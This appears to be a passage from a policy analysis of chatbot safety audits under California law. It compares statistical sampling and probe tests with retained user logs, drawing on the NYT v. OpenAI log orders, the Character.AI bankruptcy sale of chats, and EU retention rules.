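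However, apart from those trials, the law does not require these tests. It defines the audit as an assessment of "internal controls, processes, and systems". The audit report must describe the operator's policies, whether the operator followed them, and the testing of safeguards, but the operator may have done that testing itself. The auditor can demand all documents "reasonably necessary" for the audit, which might or might not include a sample of conversations. An operator could therefore pass without anyone measuring how often its chatbot breaks the rules.

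A separate duty could improve the evidence. Before releasing a new chatbot, an operator must describe how it evaluated the risks to children and, if it used only public benchmarks, justify that choice. This gives auditors a reason to ask about test questions that the developer may have seen in advance.

Supporters saw the audits as a way to hold companies to their promises. The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy told the committee that the bill "creates a real system of accountability". Some, including Children Now and Encode, wanted a stronger bill. Oakland Privacy offered its support if lawmakers amended the bill, and suggested the two-year cycle that the final law adopted. Common Sense Media also supported the bill, after dropping a ballot measure on chatbots it had proposed with OpenAI.

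TechNet, a technology trade group, argued that outside audits are expensive, expose confidential information and do not necessarily make products safer than good internal testing does. It noted that lawmakers had removed an audit requirement from SB 243 the year before. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce called the audits burdensome and ineffective, and said that European rules had created "a continuous loop of auditing". The American Innovators Network said the cost would fall disproportionately on startups, though the revenue threshold largely addresses this objection.

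The objection about effectiveness is stronger against an audit that only reviews policies than against one that measures behaviour, because a policy review could cost a lot and still leave the violation rate unknown. Internal testing lets a company choose its own prompts and judge, and the ASSERT study showed how much the judge can affect the results. The coalition also complained that the ban on attempts to "diagnose or treat" a child did not separate harmful conduct from ordinary conversation. An auditor would have the same difficulty and would need a written rubric before starting.

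### A template for reporting a finding

A court or another auditor should be able to check a finding using only the report, whatever the law requires. In the example below, the service is invented, the rule has a 2 per cent tolerance, and the operator has to prove compliance.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Rule and breach | The chatbot must name a crisis service in its next reply after a user expresses suicidal thoughts |
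| Population and period | 42,000 conversations in which California users expressed suicidal thoughts, 1–30 November 2026 |
| System | Public app, versions 4.1 and 4.2, all account types |
| Method | Simple random sample of 1,000, with the list fixed before the draw |
| Count | 12 breaches: eight missing referrals, and four conversations that the operator could not produce |
| Bound from sampling alone | Observed rate 1.2 per cent, upper bound 1.9 per cent at 95 per cent confidence |
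| Judge error | An expert panel reread 200 randomly chosen conversations that had passed and found no missed breaches |
| Bound including missed breaches | 3.9 per cent at 95 per cent confidence |
| Result | The operator has not shown that its rate is within the tolerance |
| Dates | Review finished 15 December 2026, result expires 15 March 2027 or at the next significant update |

The bound of 3.9 per cent splits the 5 per cent risk of error equally between the two sources of uncertainty. It is the sum of two upper bounds, each at 97.5 per cent confidence: 2.1 per cent for breaches the judge would flag and 1.8 per cent for those it would miss. Without the judge-error line, the operator would seem to have passed. Rereading more of the conversations that passed would settle the matter with the least work, though even with a perfect judge this operator would be only just under the limit.

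For a mystery-shopper test or a probe suite, the population line should describe the scripted conversations, not users in general. A finding based on one conversation, like Pennsylvania's, needs no statistical bound, but it should include the full record of that conversation and the number of other conversations the investigator held before finding the breach.

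## Whether tests can replace retained user logs

Samples and tests can measure how a service behaves, but they can't show what the chatbot wrote to a particular person unless that conversation is in the sample. Whether a regulator needs stored conversations therefore depends on what it would use them for.

### Six uses of logs

| Use | Can samples or tests do the job? |
|---|---|
| Estimating a violation rate | Yes |
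| Finding rare breaches | Partly |
| Reconstructing one incident | No |
| Compensating a victim | Rarely |
| Tracing the cause of a fault | Usually, if the company keeps its old software |
| Checking the company's own reports | Yes, often better than logs |

A full log adds very little to the estimate of a rate because nobody can read it all. A judge who reads 299 random conversations from a log of ten million gets the same 1 per cent bound as one who reads 299 that the company saved at random before deleting the rest. The log's one advantage is that the auditor can draw a new sample later to answer a different question.

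Rare breaches are harder to find by sampling. Suppose a service holds a million conversations a day and one in a million breaks a rule, or about 30 a month. A random sample of 30,000 of that month's conversations has only a 3 per cent chance of containing any of them. Software could search a full log for these breaches, but it could also run the same search as each conversation happens and save only what it flags. A log is still needed to search past conversations for a kind of breach that nobody had thought of. A probe suite can show that such a fault exists, but not which users it affected. If a journalist finds in June that a chatbot recommends a dangerous diet, a company with a log can warn everyone who has received that advice since January.

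A sample is almost useless for reconstructing an incident. If the company keeps one conversation in 1,000, there is a 0.1 per cent chance that it kept the disputed one. Replaying the user's messages doesn't establish what the chatbot said at the time. Suppose a family has the user's messages but not the replies, and a tester sends those messages to the same version of the chatbot 200 times. If ten of the replies are harmful, then on that evidence alone the chatbot could have harmed this user but probably didn't.

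Compensation claims pose the same difficulty, since an injured user has to prove what happened to them. A sample can support a shared claim when everyone received similar treatment, as the workers did in *Tyson Foods*. A missing break reminder might qualify, but encouragement of self-harm varies too much from user to user. Lawmakers could require courts to presume in the user's favour when the company has no record, but that would push companies to keep all their logs.

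Testers can trace the cause of a fault by changing one thing at a time, which a log doesn't allow. They can run the same prompts with last month's system prompt and this month's, or with a filter on and off. The company has to keep old models, system prompts and filter settings to make this possible. Logs help show when a fault began, but daily counts of events can do that too.

Logs are least useful for checking a company's reports, because the company wrote both. If a company reports how many crisis referrals it makes, investigators can hold 100 conversations in one day that each produce a referral, then see whether the reported count for that day rises. On a service with 500 referrals a day, chance would move the count by about 45 either way, so another 100 should be noticeable. Investigators can then check a random sample of conversations for users who needed a referral and didn't get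 one.

### What the law requires companies to keep

The EU AI Act has detailed rules on logs, but few chatbots fall under them. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically. Articles 19 and 26 require the companies that provide or use those systems to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly privacy law, sets a different period. A chatbot is generally high-risk if its intended purpose is on the Act's list, which includes assessing job applicants, grading students and triaging emergency patients. General assistants and companion chatbots are usually not high-risk, though a companion that inferred emotions from a user's voice could be.

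Even a high-risk chatbot may not have to store transcripts. Its logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system, but the Act prescribes specific contents only for remote biometric identification. Logging the time, the software version and which filter was triggered might be enough for some systems.

The 2026 amendments postponed these duties from August 2026 to December 2027 for the uses on the list, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Makers of the most powerful general-purpose models already have to document and report serious incidents, which would be difficult without keeping at least the conversations involved.

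The GDPR, by contrast, has a storage-limitation principle alongside data minimisation, which lets a company keep personal data in identifiable form only as long as its purpose requires. If 300 random conversations can measure a violation rate as well as ten million, it is hard to argue that the company needs the rest for that measurement. The accountability principle requires a company to be able to demonstrate that it complies with data protection rules, but it can usually do this with policies, deletion records and test results, without keeping every conversation.

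A law requiring every chatbot company to keep all conversations might not survive a court challenge in the EU. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the EU's Court of Justice struck down a directive that made telecoms companies store records of everyone's calls and messages for six months to two years, even though those records didn't include what people had said.

Article 18 of the GDPR lets users require a company to keep, rather than delete, data that the company no longer needs but they need for a legal claim.

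American chatbot laws require little record-keeping. California's SB 243 doesn't require operators to keep conversations, though Levi and colleagues advise them to start tracking crisis referrals now for the yearly count that the state's Office of Suicide Prevention will publish. New York's law on AI companions requires a crisis protocol and regular reminders, but no conversation log. Adam's Law requires the most, but its duty to preserve records begins only once the operator knows that conversations with its chatbot caused a child's death or serious self-harm, and an operator that deletes conversations quickly may have none left by then.

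### The New York Times and 20 million chats

A court can also order a company to keep logs. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for copying its articles, and other publishers brought similar cases. The publishers wanted ChatGPT's logs to see how often it reproduced their work.

In January 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to order "wholesale preservation" of the logs, but asked whether OpenAI could separate or anonymise the chats that users had asked it to delete. In response, OpenAI cited users' wishes and privacy laws around the world. By May, it still hadn't told the court whether it would keep those chats without an order, and the publishers had given figures suggesting there were a great many of them. On 13 May, *Order* (Wang, 2025) directed OpenAI to keep all output logs it would otherwise delete from then on, even where a user or a privacy law required deletion. The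 duty to keep newly deleted chats ended on 26 September 2025.

The publishers had asked for a sample of 120 million chats and accepted 20 million as a first step. In October, OpenAI offered to search those 20 million and hand over only the chats that involved the publishers' work. Wang's *Order* of 7 November rejected this and required all 20 million. She found that OpenAI had failed to explain why de-identification and the court's confidentiality order didn't protect users adequately. OpenAI had also relied on a sampling formula from a music publishers' case against Anthropic, but Wang noted that the judge in that case later ordered the entire sample of five million records to be handed over.

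OpenAI asked her to reconsider, but she refused. *When Chats Become Evidence* (Data Privacy and Security Insider, 2026) reports that she concluded a complete analysis needed the seemingly irrelevant chats too. Her conclusion makes statistical sense because calculating a rate requires the total number of chats, and search results alone give only the number of matches.

OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law* (2025) objected that over 99.99 per cent of the chats were unrelated to the case, which would leave fewer than 2,000 relevant ones. That is a serious privacy objection, but the rarity of relevant chats also explains why the sample is so large. If one chat in 10,000 is relevant, a sample of 300 will nearly always contain none, while a sample of 20 million will give the rate to within about 4 per cent of its value. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the orders on 5 January 2026. He found that Wang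 had adequately balanced users' privacy against the relevance of the chats, according to MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026).

In a July 2026 motion asking the court to penalise OpenAI, the publishers (News Plaintiffs, 2026) allege that the company replaced over a million of the sampled chats because it had deleted the originals, and another 731,402 because of a processing error. They argue that the replacements left too few chats in which ChatGPT had looked up their articles online. OpenAI delivered the sample in December 2025 with over 19 billion redactions, and Wang called it "unusable". A version with fewer redactions followed in January.

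The replacements would matter just as much in a compliance audit. If a million of the 20 million chats were missing and the auditor counted each one as a breach, the auditor couldn't show a breach rate below 5 per cent.

The publishers also accuse OpenAI of telling the court that it couldn't search its logs when it already had searchable ones, including 78 million de-identified chats. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million logs from before it introduced a filter against reproducing protected text. She put off an earlier request for sanctions. The court does not appear to have ruled on the July motion by early December 2026, and the publishers' allegations remain unproven. Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026) reports that the parties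 were also waiting for a decision on the main copyright claims in November.

### Character.AI's archive goes on sale

Stored chats can also outlast the company that promised to protect them. Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, while losing $8 million to $9 million a month. It planned to sell its app, models and users' chats.

Character.AI's chat archive covered more accounts than the service had monthly users. *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026) reports 12 million monthly users worldwide, while *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) reports that the chats on offer came from over 21 million US accounts, 2.1 million of them registered to minors. The data on offer also included IP addresses, location details and the risk scores that the company had given,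 for safety purposes, to users it flagged.

The US Trustee, the Justice Department office that oversees bankruptcies, called the company's privacy policy "ambiguous" and quoted a Character.AI chatbot telling a user that it would not share their conversation without permission. Such a promise doesn't necessarily stop a sale. A US bankruptcy court can approve a sale that conflicts with a company's privacy policy, after the appointment of an independent privacy ombudsman and a hearing, unless someone shows that the sale would break other laws.

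Events then moved quickly:

| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| 14 October | 39 states and the District of Columbia notify the court of their interest in the case |
| 30 October | Judge Brendan Shannon encourages the company to consider an ombudsman but doesn't require one |
| 14 November | The company picks Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, formed the day before, to open the bidding at $10 million |
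| 17 November | The judge orders the appointment of an ombudsman |
| 20 November | The states object to the sale terms |
| 24 November | The company names the fund behind the bidder |
| 2 December | The company announces that Smirks and Pangs has won |
| 7–8 December | Date set for the hearing on whether to approve the sale |

Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* that the draft contract omitted all nine conditions the states had requested on the data. Hong found that the opening bid placed no limits on how the buyer could use or pass on the chats. Brinsa adds that the deal depended on a court order allowing the chats to be transferred without asking users again.

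The terms have since changed so that the buyer will receive no accounts or data from users under 18, according to the company's announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Adults' chat histories will move with the app so that people can keep using it, and the company denies that this amounts to selling data to a data buyer. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that the bid is worth over $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash. Disney won a separate $20 million licence that excludes the chats.

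The exclusion depends on knowing who is under 18. The states told the court that minors used the service without adequate age checks from 2022 to 2025, so many children's chats are probably in accounts that list an adult.

Deleting the chats wouldn't necessarily undo their use. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, points out that Character.AI trained its models on users' conversations. The states asked the judge to exclude models trained on sensitive data, and cited cases in which the Federal Trade Commission made companies destroy such models, including a 2022 order over data from children under 13 in a weight-loss programme.

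### Arguments for and against replacing logs

A conversation that no longer exists can't leak, turn up in a lawsuit or pass to a buyer. In Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*, Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, similarly argued of OpenAI that a company that cared about privacy wouldn't collect so much data to begin with.

Most chatbot companies keep chats even when no rule requires it, because users like to return to them. Switching an audit from logs to samples does not shrink that archive unless the law also limits what the company may keep for itself. A retention rule would mostly add chats that users delete or hold in a temporary mode, which are likely to be among the most private.

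Tests, mainly black-box ones, also produce evidence that the company doesn't control. A mystery shopper keeps their own recording, which the company can't lose, while a sample of live traffic still comes from the company's systems. The fight over the 20 million chats shows how long two sides can argue about a record that only one of them holds. But a log can also be the best evidence against the company that made it, because the software recorded the conversation before anyone complained.

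However, a low violation rate does not address the complaint of someone the chatbot has harmed. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in October 2024, eight months after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. She alleged that its chatbot had drawn him into a sexually exploitative relationship and reinforced his suicidal thoughts. The case, since settled, depended on what the chatbot had written to him, which no test of the service could have established.

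Supporters of deletion can reply that a company could save such conversations as soon as anyone reports a problem, without keeping everyone else's. This is a good answer when the report comes quickly, but a user who has died can't report the problem, and a family may not learn for months that a child was talking to a chatbot.

The other main argument for keeping logs is that the most serious breaches may be too rare to appear in a sample. Live detection software can catch some of them while exposing far fewer conversations, but a company that keeps its logs can recheck old conversations when better detectors become available.

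A company that can delete user logs whenever it likes can delete the ones that embarrass it. A regulator can guard against this by setting one deletion schedule for all conversations and testing whether the company follows it.

The case for keeping every conversation for a short time seems strong to anyone who cares about individual victims. It is much weaker for keeping them all for years, because most of the benefit comes from a tiny number of conversations that a company could save in other ways.

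### Ways of keeping less

**A short buffer with a random sample.** The company keeps every conversation for a fixed number of days, then deletes all but a random fraction. OpenAI already has something like the buffer. According to the News Plaintiffs, it stores logs in searchable 30-day tables before deleting or compressing them. If a service has N conversations a day, a buffer of b days, and a fraction f that it keeps for r days in total, then:

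conversations held = N × (b + f × (r − b))

When f is small, the amount of log data retained depends almost entirely on the length of the buffer. The auditor should control the random selection, as with any sample of live traffic.

The software can count how often it shows a crisis referral or a break reminder without storing anything about the user. SB 243's yearly figure works this way. A sudden drop in the count is a useful sign that an update has broken something. But the count leaves out any veiled messages about suicide that the chatbot fails to recognize.

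Under complaint-based retention, when someone reports a conversation, the provider preserves it along with, say, the previous 30 days of logs on that account. Users, relatives, doctors and coroners should all be able to request this. The provider can preserve a conversation without letting the requester read it, which matters if the requester is an abusive partner.

**Records held by the user.** The company can give users a copy that a court will be able to trust:

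1. After each reply, the company's software combines the user's message, the reply, the time, the software version and a code from the previous exchange.
2. It adds a digital signature, which only the company can create but anyone can check.
3. The user's device stores the text and the signature, and the company deletes its own copy.

If the user later changes a word or removes a message from the middle, the signatures no longer match. The user could still leave off the end of the conversation, so a court would have to ask whether more followed. The larger problem is that phones get lost, parents may not know the passcode, and someone else in the home may read the record.

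In a sealed-log system, the company encrypts each conversation with a separate key and splits that key into three parts, any two of which can rebuild it. The company, a court-appointed custodian and the privacy regulator each hold one part. After a set time, the custodian and the regulator destroy theirs. A hacker who stole the company's files, or a buyer who acquired them in bankruptcy, couldn't read the conversations.

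Sealing logs protects users only to the extent that courts limit which logs are opened. Wang's orders covered deleted chats and millions of people who had no part in the dispute, so a law on sealed logs should limit each order to named accounts and dates. Inspectors would also have to check that the sealed text matches the actual conversations, for example by holding test conversations and then having those logs opened.

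### Two designs for a million conversations a day

Both designs below keep a random one in 1,000 conversations for 90 days. They also keep ten conversations a day in which a classifier has detected suicidal thoughts, and freeze conversations after a complaint. The lean design deletes everything else after one day, while the buffered design keeps it sealed for 30 days.

To compare them, suppose 1,000 people a year report serious harm from a conversation: 200 within a day, another 450 within 30 days, and the other 350 later in the year. These figures are invented, and the last row of the table depends heavily on them.

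| | Lean design | Buffered design |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations held at any time | about 1.1 million | about 30.1 million |
| Random conversations available each month | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| Upper bound if none of them breaks the rule | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Upper bound for conversations flagged as suicidal, from 300 clean ones | 1% | 1% |
| Reported incidents recoverable each year | about 200 | about 650 |

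The bounds are identical because they depend on how many conversations the judge reads. The extra 29 million conversations do not improve the routine estimate of the violation rate, though with a court's permission an auditor could use them to investigate a newly discovered problem from the past month. Their main benefit is the recovery of the other 450 incidents in a year, or one for about every 64,000 extra conversations in storage.

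Keeping every conversation for a full year would recover all 1,000 incidents but require storing 365 million conversations. Compared with the buffered design, the company would store nearly a million more conversations for each additional incident recovered. If half of the 350 people who report late had signed copies on their phones, the buffered design would recover about 175 of their incidents with no extra storage by the company.

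The answer could change with different reporting delays. If most families took three months to discover a harmful conversation, a 30-day buffer would miss nearly all of their cases, and a longer sealed period would be easier to justify. Regulators can measure the delay by asking operators for the dates of the conversation and the report in each past complaint.
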